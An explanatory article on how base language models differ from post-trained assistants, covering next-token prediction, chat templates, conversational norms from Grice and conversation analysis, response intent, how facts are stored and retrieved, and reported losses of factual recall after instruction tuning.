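# What base language models know, and the conversational norms they lack

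## Pretraining, post-training and the norms of conversation

A base model is a large language model that has finished the first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text, but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Developers make chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude by training base models further until they answer questions and carry out requests. Researchers study base models partly to find out which features of an assistant come from the first stage and which from the later training. This is hard because a base model can often produce text that doesn't appear when someone simply types a question into it.

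### Predicting the next token

In the narrow technical sense, a language model is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it, by assigning a probability to each word that could follow (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). For example, after the text "So long and thanks for", a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Models actually predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are close to whole words. German is split into smaller pieces. For example, the 12 words in the title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy make 27 tokens.

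The text a person supplies is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the completion. A program produces the completion by sampling. It draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, has the model compute new probabilities for the longer text, and draws again. The same prompt can therefore give different completions on different runs, so a single completion is weak evidence about a model. A setting called temperature controls how much the runs vary. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 raises the probability of the most likely word from 0.44 to 0.95, and the completions become nearly identical.

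Pretraining is the stage that makes the predictions good. According to Lambert, in *Lecture 1*, of a course on post-training, developers often use 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, from the web, books, code and other documents. Patel (2025), in *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, builds up the objective step by step. The probability that a model gives to a whole text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end. These products are tiny. With a vocabulary of 32,000 equally likely tokens, a sentence of nine tokens has a probability of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁴¹. So one takes logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, and puts a minus sign in front to get a positive quantity to minimise:

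$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $T$ is the number of tokens in the text. If the text in the example continues with "all", the loss at that position is −log 0.44, or about 0.82; if it continues with "that", the loss is about 2.53. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the average loss over all the training text.

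This formula has no term for a user, a request, or whether a sentence is true. A forum thread in which nobody answers the opening question counts toward the sum in the same way as an encyclopedia article.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) argue in *Position* that a base model's objective rewards only plausibility, meaning what is statistically likely to come next, and that better training text does not change this. Good textbooks print wrong answers on purpose, to teach students what to avoid. In one large pretraining corpus, they found a demonstration of a common mistake in supply-and-demand analysis. After training on enough pages like that, a model might follow the word "Answer:" with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong, which would be a good continuation. Correct answers are therefore not the target of pretraining, though they need not be rare. The most likely ending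 for "The square root of 4 is" is also the correct one, and a model needs the fact to predict it.

### What post-training adds

Post-training covers all the later work that turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which continues training on examples of requests paired with good responses. The loss function stays the same, and as Patel puts it, the procedure is "no different from pre-training" apart from the data. Chan and colleagues describe one adjustment, in which only response tokens count towards the loss, so the model is trained to predict responses but not requests.

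In preference optimisation, a person or another model marks one of two responses to the same prompt as better, and training makes that response more probable relative to the other. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of a user who asks whether garlic helps with colds. The preferred response is that it can help but may make you stink; the rejected one is that garlic might be among the best natural antibiotics.

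In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, these are scored, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score can come from a second model trained on people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the final answer. The course notes *CS 2881r AI Safety Week 2 Modern LLM Training* describe this as directing a model more by incentive than by example.

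The distinction between base and post-trained models has blurred somewhat. Many developers now end pretraining with mid-training, which uses a smaller, better selection of text that often leans towards mathematics and code. Lambert says this is making base models more flexible. A finding about GPT-3, from 2020, may therefore not apply to a base model from 2026.

Chat products rely on a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. Patel explains that ordinary words make poor markers because users can type them too. For example, if a developer labels the turns "User:" and "Model:", a user might ask how the label "User:" is used in training, which puts the label in the middle of a question. Developers can avoid this by adding new tokens to the vocabulary that ordinary text cannot produce. After instruction tuning, the marker that opens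 the assistant's turn reliably signals that a response comes next, whatever the user typed. Patel gives the example of the phrase "alligator and crocodile". It is not a question, and the obvious way to continue it would be to finish the sentence, but a chat model compares the two animals.

The end-of-text token marks where a text stops, and generation ends when the sampling program draws it. In pretraining, this token typically separates one document from the next, so a base model learns to give it a high probability where an article or web page would end. In instruction tuning, it comes after each response, so the tuned model learns to give it a high probability where a reply is complete, which may be after three words.

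### What a question calls for

People in conversation don't need special tokens to tell when a turn is over or what kind of remark should come next, because they share expectations about both. These expectations are conversational norms, and philosophers and sociologists described them long before chatbots existed.

The best-known account is by the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, starts from the observation that talk is normally a cooperative effort with some common purpose or direction. His cooperative principle asks speakers to make each contribution "such as is required, at the stage at which it occurs", by that purpose. More specific maxims fall under four headings:

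- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange needs, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false or lack evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

Grice saw conversation as a form of cooperation. A helper should hand over exactly four screws if a car repair needs four at that point, and shouldn't hand a book, even a good one, to someone mixing a cake. Grice's cooperative principle also explains how listeners work out what a speaker wants from the words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* gives the example of someone who asks "Could you close the door?" The hearer usually closes the door instead of just saying yes.

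Grice's "dull" explanation for why people behave like this was that they learn the habit in childhood and stopping would take effort. He wanted a better explanation, and hoped to show that anyone who cares about the goals of conversation, such as getting information and influencing others, has a reason to follow the principle. He was not certain that he could.

Grice's principle is very general. Conversation analysis, the branch of sociology that works from recordings of everyday talk, describes questions more exactly. Schegloff and Sacks (1973), in *Opening up Closings*, introduce the adjacency pair, two consecutive utterances by different speakers in which the type of the first limits what the second can be. A greeting pairs with a greeting, an offer with an acceptance or refusal, and a question with an answer. Their basic rule is that once a speaker has produced a recognisable first part,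 that speaker should stop and the next should supply the matching second part.

This is a norm, and more than a regularity, because people notice when it fails. Schegloff and Sacks quote a story about a man who was arranging a trip to San Francisco by telephone. His hosts had booked and paid for his room, and he asked them to make a reservation for his parents as well. There was a deep silence at the other end. He then added that his parents would pay for themselves. It was the hosts' turn to speak, and he treated their silence as a reaction to his request.

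Written text contains plenty of evidence of the norm that questions should be answered. In interviews, help pages and novels, answers follow questions because the writers were following the norm or depicting people who did, and a model that learns to predict such text learns the pattern. But many written questions, such as those in exam papers, questionnaires and rhetorical asides, get no answer on the page, which is why a base model may continue a question with more questions. Only a participant in a conversation can be obliged to answer, and the pretraining loss doesn't make the model a participant.

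### Capability and default

A base model may be able to answer questions even if it doesn't do so by default. A capability is what some prompt can bring out of a model. A default is what the model does with a bare request, meaning a question or instruction with no surrounding text to show that a reply is due. Almost anything one might want from an assistant can be a capability of a model without being its default.

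| | Capability (some prompt brings it out) | Default (after a bare request) |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | "The capital of Germany is" leads to "Berlin" | "What is the capital of Germany?" may lead to "Berlin" or to more quiz questions |
| A style | Two clauses of a contract lead to a third in the same legal prose | No fixed style; it varies with the wording of the request |
| Answering a question | A page of questions and answers leads to another answer | An answer is one likely continuation among several |
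| Holding an opinion | An essay with a clear point of view leads to more of the same view | Possibly no settled view; repeated samples may disagree |

The right-hand column shows what one would expect from the training objective. Researchers have to find out by experiment how closely a particular model fits it, and they test base models in three main ways.

The most direct way to test a base model is to give it a bare request and read its output. This measures what the model does by default and very little else. Jurafsky and Martin report that an early GPT model, when asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, produced a request to explain gravity to a six-year-old. That output revealed almost nothing about whether the model could have explained the moon landing.

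Researchers look for the capability by writing a prompt that resembles a document or transcript in which the desired text would naturally come next. To get a translation, the example prompt in the lecture slides for Berkeley CS 288's *Posttraining* (2026) lists several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its Chinese translation, but leaves the last translation blank. This is called a few-shot prompt. For a factual question, putting "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it may be enough.

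The examples may sometimes teach the model what is being tested, but often they seem to identify the task and the format, while the model supplies the rest from pretraining. Jurafsky and Martin point to studies in which even examples with incorrect answers improved performance.

A failure with such a prompt is harder to interpret than a success. Chan and colleagues object to treating a base model's output as a genuine attempt at the right answer. They compare this to training a system to tell benign tumours from malignant ones, then testing how well it predicts the patients' gender. Its errors would show little about how a system trained to predict gender would behave. Similarly, a base model's mistake on a logic puzzle may reflect a limit on its abilities, or only a prompt that made a mistake a likely continuation. They would apply the same caution to correct answers, which can be by-products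 of simple patterns in the wording. Researchers can check for this by rewording the prompt and seeing whether the model still answers correctly, but no number of failed prompts rules out a better one.

Researchers can also compare a base model with its tuned version. Lambert gives an example with the prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base model, Llama 3.1 405B, continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model, names Bush in a full sentence, adds the dates of his two terms, and stops. Both completions contain the fact. Pairs like this are consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the claim that post-training teaches a model little beyond which format to use, but they don't establish it. Post-training also exposes a model to new text and new feedback, so when a tuned model does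 better, the improvement may come from a new capability or from easier access to an old one. To tell which, researchers have to look for a prompt that makes the base model do as well as the tuned one.

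## Continuing a text and replying to a person

If someone types "What is the capital of Germany?" and a model writes "Berlin", the model has continued the text and also replied to the person. If it writes "What is the capital of France?" instead, it has continued the text plausibly but has not replied. Response intent is a model's tendency to treat a prompt as addressed to it and to reply. The term describes only the model's behaviour, not what goes on inside it. A model has response intent to the extent that it completes bare requests with replies.

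The ability to answer is a separate matter. A model that replies "Munich" has shown response intent and got the fact wrong.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured whether base models answer questions separately from whether they can solve them. They gave six base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, with no surrounding text. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each output was an answer, correct or not, or only continued the text. DeepSeek-V3-Base, by far the largest of the six, had the lowest rate of answering. Putting the questions into a short transcript between a "User" and an "Assistant" raised the rate for the DeepSeek and Llama models. With a suitable prompt and eight attempts at each question, every model solved some of the problems, so the low rate for DeepSeek-V3-Base did not come from an inability to do the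 mathematics.

The three Qwen2.5 models, by contrast, answered 100% of the bare questions, so a model labeled "base" can still reply by default. Liu and colleagues suspect that the developers included text in pretraining that joined questions directly to their answers.

*Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* reports that, given an instruction, base models assign a higher probability to a good response than to a good response to a different, randomly chosen instruction. The models therefore already link requests to fitting replies. But the paper also reports that they assign still higher probabilities to strings that are not good responses to anything.

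### Requests that lead to more requests

The best-known example is OpenAI's request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old. In January 2022, OpenAI replaced GPT-3 as the default model for its customers with InstructGPT, a version trained further on human demonstrations and rankings. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) explains that GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, "rather than to safely perform the language task that the user wants", and compares the two models' completions of the moon-landing request. GPT-3 wrote four more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution to a six-year-old. InstructGPT's completion began "People went to the moon".

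GPT-3's four lines could sensibly continue a list of writing exercises, since each keeps the verb and the six-year-old but moves to another scientific topic. OpenAI picked the example to introduce a new product, so it doesn't show how often GPT-3 behaved this way.

Newer base models still behave this way. The University of New Mexico's teaching page *How language models are trained* (2026) ran four prompts three times each on Ministral-3-8B-Base, which Mistral released in December 2025. It used no chat template and a temperature of 0.1. The prompt "List three causes of World War I." produced what looks like a page from a homework-help website, with the asker's username, a timestamp from November 2013, a heading that announces one answer, and the username of someone who answered five minutes later. The output names no causes of the war. The teaching page suggests that it may be a fragment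 of the training text, reproduced word for word.

### Which document is this?

The same sentence can appear in many kinds of document, and what follows it depends on the kind. One can therefore write the probability of the next piece of text as a weighted average:

$$p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_d p(d \mid \text{prompt}) \; p(\text{next} \mid \text{prompt}, d)$$

Here $d$ is a kind of document. The first factor is the probability that the prompt comes from a document of that kind, and the second is the probability of the continuation if it does. This rule of probability holds for any way of sorting documents. A model that predicts well has to arrive at roughly the same total, but it need not store a list of document types or work out the two factors separately.

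Suppose "What is the capital of Germany?" could come from a quiz sheet, a forum thread or a page of frequently asked questions (FAQ). The numbers below are invented.

| | Weight after the bare question | Chance that an answer comes next | Weight with "Q:" and "A:" added | Chance that an answer comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz sheet | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Forum thread | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.80 |
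| FAQ | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| All three together | 1.00 | 0.295 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

After the bare question, the chance of an answer is 0.50 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.295. If the chance of another question is 0.85 on a quiz sheet, 0.10 in a forum thread and 0.02 in an FAQ, the total chance of another question is 0.459. The model is then more likely to produce a question about France than an answer, even though its answer would be "Berlin" in any of the three documents.

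Adding "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it changes the weights. If 2% of quiz sheets, 2% of forum threads and 42% of FAQs use this format, multiplying each old weight by its percentage gives 0.010, 0.006 and 0.084. Dividing by their sum, 0.100, gives the FAQ a new weight of 0.84. The label "A:" also makes an answer more likely within each kind of document, although a quiz sheet may still leave a blank line for the pupil. Together, these two effects raise the chance of an answer to 0.90. Most of the rise comes from the new weights, which alone would give 0.78.

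The model's own output also shifts the weights. If it follows the bare question with a second question, the weight on the quiz sheet rises from 0.50 to about 0.93 (0.425/0.459), and the chance of a third question is about 0.79. Sampling one extra question can therefore lead to a list of questions like GPT-3's.

Temperature also affects how often a model answers a question. If an answer, another question and everything else were each a single token, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.1 would raise the chance of another question from 0.459 to about 0.99. Runs at 0.1, such as those from the University of New Mexico, therefore show a model's most likely continuation but can't show how often it would have answered at a higher temperature.

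*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) provides some experimental support for this picture. The researchers fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest. This could bring its performance on reasoning problems close to that of its counterpart after reinforcement learning. Small differences between openings mattered. On requests that raised safety concerns, one opening containing "Okay" led to more selective refusals than another that looked almost the same. A model can't learn mathematics from two tokens, so the opening must have selected a way of continuing that the model already had.

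### Other ways of failing to reply

A base model that follows a question with a list of further questions gives no reply. In other failures, it gives a good reply and then goes wrong, or it writes a reply meant for someone else.

A base model may write both sides of a dialogue. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) tested a Qwen model on school mathematics problems formatted as a transcript between a user and an assistant. Before reinforcement learning, the model often finished its reasoning and then started a new user turn. Its score fell sharply because the scoring program expected a single turn. In real transcripts, a user message usually follows the assistant's answer, so accurate prediction leads to this failure. Writing the user's turn breaks the turn-taking rule that Schegloff and Sacks described, because one speaker takes both parts.

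Base models also write for too long. A reply may be complete after one sentence, but most paragraphs on the web are followed by another, and *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* reports that the end-of-text token becomes the most likely next token far too late. Evaluators often use methods outside the model to stop the output. For example, *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), which tests base models on tool use, uses software that cuts off the output when a chosen string of characters appears.

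Repetition is a related problem with a different cause. A base model may write a reasonable first sentence and then several variations on it, and each variation makes the next more likely. Low temperatures make this worse, so the repetition is partly due to the sampling settings.

Several failures can occur in one completion. Jozdien (2023) gave GPT-3 a question in a "Q:" and "A:" wrapper. The model followed the instruction, then began to repeat itself and made up new questions. Jozdien argues that instruction following was therefore not a new capability in InstructGPT, and that working without the wrapper isn't a qualitative difference. That is fair for the first line of the output, but a user who wants one answer also needs the model to stop after giving it, and the wrapper did not make GPT-3 stop.

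The last failure is addressing the wrong audience. On the homework-help page that Ministral produced, one user of the website asks the question and another answers it. The person who typed the prompt is not part of the exchange. Even if the page had gone on to list three correct causes, it would have answered that person only by coincidence.

### Chat markers that a base model has not learned

A chat template marks where a reply is due, but these markers don't always get a base model to reply. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) report that prompts in the chat format made a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, produce gibberish. To compare how the base and tuned versions talk about themselves, they had to give the base model plain text that began "Answer the following question". They conclude that the chat format comes from post-training and is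 not a property of the underlying weights.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a base model may recognize only a few special tokens, which mark the beginning of a text, its end, and padding. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers gave their chat markers random numerical representations before pretraining and left them unchanged until mid-training. Until then, the marker for the assistant's turn gives the model no evidence about what kind of document it is continuing. Ordinary words such as "Question:" work better because they appeared in training documents, followed by answers.

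However, other base models produce sensible text after chat markers, and model size does not seem to explain the difference. Liu and colleagues tested two Qwen2.5 mathematics models on MATH500, a benchmark of 500 problems. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solved.

| Base model | No template | Four worked examples | Chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 61.8 | 50.4 | 33.0 |
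| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 69.0 | 61.6 | 50.6 |

Both models did worse with the markers, but a model that solves a third of these problems is not writing gibberish. The 1.5B model is also smaller than the one Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used.

Results for more recent models are mixed. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* tested eight base models using the chat templates of their tuned versions. On BFCL, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls software tools in the correct format, six scored zero, while the other two, both Qwen3.5 base models, produced valid calls. A score of zero is weaker evidence than gibberish output, because a fluent answer in plain English would also score zero. On ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, replacing the chat template with a format made for base models made little difference.

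Even for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it is unclear how consistently chat markers produce gibberish. *DUET* (2026) trained this model with reinforcement learning and put the markers around every prompt. Such training can reward the model only if it sometimes answers correctly, so the markers would be an odd choice if they always produced gibberish. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen mention the problem in a note on method but don't say how often it occurred. Differences in the exact prompt or the sampling settings might explain the conflict.

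The most likely explanation for the whole pattern is that some developers include chat-formatted text before they release a base model and others do not. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) took the changes that post-training had made to one model and added them to an 8B base model of a different type. The resulting model's behavior depended heavily on the chat markers. It fell into loops on 12 of 20 instruction-following prompts with the chat template of the base model's own family, but on only one with the format that the other model had learned in post-training.

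### Hard cases

Continuing a text and replying to a person can produce the same output. If a user pastes in part of an FAQ that ends with a question, a base model and a tuned model may write the same answer, so the answer alone is not evidence of response intent. The difference will probably appear after the answer, when the base model goes on to the next question in the FAQ and the tuned model stops.

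Suppose a user pastes in an exam paper with nine numbered questions and nothing else. A base model is likely to write question ten. A tuned model may answer all nine, which is the right reply to a student who wants to check their work, but a teacher who is still writing the paper would rather have question ten. Response intent therefore can't simply mean answering the questions on the page, because the user isn't always the one asking them. Working out which kind of user pasted the paper is a further ability, and a model can respond to the user and still guess wrong.

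Rhetorical questions also show that replying differs from answering. Someone who types "Who doesn't love a long weekend?" wants agreement, a joke, or perhaps a complaint about having to work on Saturday. A list of people who dislike long weekends would answer the question but be a poor reply. A base model might instead continue the text as a newspaper column or a hotel advert, which wouldn't respond to the user at all. The list does at least reply to the user, so it shows response intent but fails Grice's maxim of relation. Patel's "alligator and crocodile" is the opposite case, a phrase with no question in it that a chat model treats as a request.

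Tuned assistants can also address the wrong people. In one conversation, OpenAI's o3 was summarising what Reddit users had written for a user who had made a request, and it used the phrase "Many of you", as if the Reddit users were reading its reply. This may be a remnant of pretraining, with the forum text briefly outweighing the chat format and making a forum post the more likely continuation. But one conversation is not enough to establish this, because post-training may also have included summaries written for a group of readers, in which case the phrase would have nothing to do with pretraining.

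### Does any language model intend to communicate?

One objection to the word "intent" applies to tuned models as much as to base models. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers use language to convey. They argue that a system trained on text alone cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets, because text contains only the expressions.

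Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story about an octopus. Two people are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually starts replying in place of one of them. Small talk goes well. Then the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks for help making a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a stick or a bear and has nothing useful to send. Bender and Koller say that even the successful replies had no meaning of the octopus's own, and that the islander made sense of them by reading intent into them.

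Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher, applied a similar argument to chatbots in *Talking about Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2022. He says that someone who asks a model who first walked on the Moon is really asking which words are likely to follow certain other words in human text. In his view, a system that predicts sequences is not the kind of thing that could have communicative intent, even when it is built into a program that manages dialogue. If he is right, neither InstructGPT's explanation of the moon landing nor GPT-3's list of requests was a communicative act.

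One reply is that predicting text well requires a model of the people who write it. In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas argued that a language model can infer the beliefs and goals of a passage's likely author and use them to predict what comes next. This gives the model a representation of communicative intent, but it doesn't follow that the model has such intent itself, so Shanahan could accept much of Andreas's argument.

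Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald challenged the objection more directly in 2024, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They point out that a model can make up a new name and use it to refer to something new, which is hard to explain if all its words borrow their meaning from human authors. According to interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald say that an interpretationist can credit language models with intentions without believing they are conscious. The disagreement is therefore mostly about what an intention is, and more transcripts from base models are unlikely to resolve it.

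Bender and Koller's argument may also apply less strongly to tuned models than to base models. They accept that training data linking questions to their answers contains more than form, and that a system might learn some aspects of meaning from it. Instruction tuning uses roughly this kind of data. Shanahan objects to the kind of system rather than to its training data, so he makes no such exception.

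Researchers can set this dispute aside by defining response intent in terms of behaviour. Bender, Shanahan and Lederman could all accept that DeepSeek-V3-Base answers bare questions less often than Qwen2.5-7B. Under this definition, a model can also have response intent to a degree, as when it begins a reply but fails to end it.

How often a model replies doesn't show whether it is replying to a person or continuing a transcript in which an assistant replies, because the behaviour is the same in both cases. In terms of the document-weighing example, post-training and the chat template put nearly all the weight on one kind of document, a conversation in which the next turn is a reply. A high rate of replying doesn't show understanding either. ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned a user's statements back into questions, replied to almost everything anyone typed.

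## Stored facts and how they are retrieved

A model can get a fact wrong for several reasons. If it gives the wrong area for a lake, it may never have learned the figure, or it may have learned the figure but failed to retrieve it when asked that particular question. It may also have had several candidate figures and picked one without any sign of doubt.

### What it means to know a fact

A language model knows a fact if some prompt reliably recovers it without giving the answer away. Lucky guesses don't count, and a model that outputs "yes" for every yes-or-no question gets about half of them right. Researchers therefore test many facts of the same kind with the same form of prompt and compare the model's score with the score expected from guessing.

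Under this definition knowledge is a capability, and one good prompt is enough to show it. That can be less than a user wants. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, give the example of a model that completes "Abraham Lincoln was born in" correctly but might not be able to answer a question about which city he was born in. Such a model knows the fact, but someone who asks the question won't get it. It helps to separate three things:

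- Storing a fact means that training has left information in the parameters from which someone could recover the fact, by a prompt or by other means such as further training.
- Retrieving a fact means that a particular prompt leads the model to produce it.
- Asserting a fact means that the model gives it to someone as its answer.

A model can retrieve a fact without asserting it. For example, when it adds a correct line to a list of lakes and their areas, it produces the fact without telling anyone that it is true. Asserting is a conversational act, so it is subject to Grice's maxim of quality, under which speakers shouldn't say what they lack evidence for.

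### Learning a fact from one wording or from several

It is hard to tell how a model trained on the web learned a fact, because the training text may contain the test question and its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people, each with a random name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program wrote a biography of each person with one sentence per attribute, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. Anya Briar Forger, for example, was born on October 2, 1996, grew up in Princeton, studied Communications at MIT and worked for Meta Platforms in Menlo Park.

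Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a small GPT-2-style model on these biographies alone. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. The fine-tuning could teach the model what the questions meant and what form an answer should take, but the test answers had to come from the biographies.

When each person had a single biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model correctly predicted the first token of an attribute from the preceding text more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Accuracy was highest for birth dates, which always came straight after the name, at 33%. A larger model with more training also failed, even after going through the biographies 1,350 times. Giving each person five biographies, with different wordings and shuffled sentences, raised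 the score to 96.6%.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers about people absent from fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out what the model had learned from a single biography, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, simple classifiers that try to read information from a model's internal state. They froze the model and tested how early in a biography a probe could identify the person's employer. Its accuracy stayed around 2% until the token just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. The model had linked the employer to everything before it, in effect learning that the person born on October 2, 1996, who studied Communications at MIT, works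 for Meta. A question that contains only the name "Anya Briar Forger" omits most of the details the model had linked to the employer.

After the model was pretrained on five shuffled biographies per person, the probe could identify the employer almost perfectly as soon as the person's name had appeared. This is probably because of what reduces the pretraining loss. If the employer always follows the same five sentences, the model can predict it perfectly from those sentences, and linking it to the name wouldn't reduce the loss further. Shuffling means any attribute may come straight after the name, so the model has to make that link to predict well.

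The model trained on one biography per person knows where Forger works, by the definition above, but it can state this only when the prompt includes most of her biography. A model can therefore store a fact that users can't easily retrieve, and more instruction tuning may not fix this. The fine-tuned model could answer nearly every question about the people in its fine-tuning data but still failed on questions about the other people.

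Facts are easier to retrieve after training on real text than in this experiment, partly because famous people have many biographies even if most people have one. When Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about those people had not changed. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect. The model seems to have learned from the celebrities' biographies to associate attributes with names, and to have done the same for everyone else.

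Web text also contains questions with answers. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into pretraining, the model answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even though the training data contained only one biography of each of them. If Liu and colleagues are right that Qwen2.5's developers put question-and-answer text into pretraining, that text may have affected which facts the model can retrieve as well as how readily it replies.

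These results are three years old and come from models with at most 682 million parameters, trained on little besides biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results from a follow-up with 20 million people and a one-billion-parameter model. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of biographies and also treats varied wording as crucial for knowledge that goes beyond memorisation. Every retrieval score comes from a model that had trained on questions and answers, either during pretraining or afterwards, so the scores don't show how well a few-shot prompt would have worked on a model pretrained on biographies alone.

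### The instruction tax

Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, report that several tuned models retrieve fewer facts than their base models, and call this loss an instruction tax. The result may be surprising, since a tuned model has had the same pretraining as its base model and then practice at answering.

One paper describes an entry to a 2026 competition in which a model of up to 32 billion parameters has to supply facts from memory, with no searching and no fine-tuning. Each item names a subject and a relation, and the model must give every correct answer. The six relations are a place's area, a venue's seating capacity, a country's neighbours, the stock exchanges that list a company, the city where a person died, and the winners of an award. A number counts as correct if it is within 5% of the reference. For lists, the score penalises both omissions and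 false entries. If an award has five winners and the model names four people, three of them correctly, it scores 2 × 3 / (5 + 4), or 0.67. Sometimes the right answer is an empty list, for instance when the item asks where a person died and that person is still alive.

Khalil and Mourad prompt the base model with completed examples. To get the area of the Russian lake Vygozero, they list five finished sentences, such as "The total area of Lake Victoria is 68800 square kilometres", and end with "The total area of Vygozero is". The five examples range from small areas to large ones, so that they don't bias the model towards numbers of one size. For relations that can have an empty answer, about a third of the examples end in "none". The prompt looks like an unfinished list, with no question or instruction, and base models continue that kind of text well.

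The program then samples between 64 and 256 completions and cuts each one off at the first line break, because a base model tends to keep generating text after the answer. For numbers, it groups the samples that lie within 5% of one another and returns the median of the largest group. For lists, it keeps the names whose share of the samples reaches a threshold, which Khalil and Mourad fitted separately for each relation. A city of death, for example, must appear in at least 40% of the samples. If no name reaches the threshold, the program returns an empty list.

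To choose a model, Khalil and Mourad ran a smaller test on 100 questions about area, with 8 to 12 samples for each of several wordings. They tested the base models on completion prompts and the tuned models on both completion prompts and chat. The "vote" columns below give the share of questions on which the most common answer was right. The next column gives the share on which the right answer appeared in at least one sample, which they call the ceiling. The last column gives the drop in score on the full competition task when they replaced the base model with the tuned one and changed nothing else in the system.

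| Model family | Base vote, completion | Tuned vote, chat | Tuned vote, completion | Ceiling, base → tuned | Cost of the tuned weights, full task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-27b | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.95 → 0.69 | 0.085 |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.84 → 0.47 | 0.085 |
| gemma-2-27b | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.82 → 0.77 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.90 → 0.87 | 0.016 |

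The vote scores are slightly too high because Khalil and Mourad picked each model's best wording using the same 100 questions they scored. This could help one model more than another, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 0.29.

On the official test, gemma-3-27b scored 0.684 as a base model with completion prompts and 0.568 as a tuned model through chat. The gap was largest for area (0.820 against 0.617) and smallest for neighbouring countries (0.958 against 0.946). The two models also used different procedures, with the tuned model proposing answers, checking each with a yes-or-no question and combining the results statistically. When both models used the same completion system, the gap shrank from 0.116 to 0.085, so about three quarters of the original gap comes from the weights.

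That supports Khalil and Mourad's claim that the weights cause the tax, at least for Gemma 3, but it doesn't support a general claim about instruction tuning. The tax on the full task was negligible for Mistral-Nemo and zero for gemma-2-27b, which has the same size and developer as gemma-3-27b. Khalil and Mourad say that the tax depends on how a developer tunes a model, and that four families are too few to tell how widely it applies.

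### Are the missing answers gone?

The tuned gemma-3-27b's ceiling fell from 0.95 to 0.69, which means that the right answer disappeared from the samples for about a quarter of the questions. Khalil and Mourad cite this as evidence that the model "forgot facts it learned", but an answer can be missing from a dozen samples and still have a fair probability. If the model gives the right answer 5% of the time, 12 samples will miss it more often than not (0.95¹² is about 0.54). With 64 samples, the chance of missing it falls to about 4%.

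Tuning can also lower the ceiling without removing anything, by concentrating a model's probability on its most likely answer so that the alternatives, including some correct ones, become rare. This can't be the whole explanation, because the most likely answer would stay the same and the vote score should hardly change. For gemma-3-27b, the vote score fell from 0.88 to 0.58, so tuning must have changed the most likely answer on many questions.

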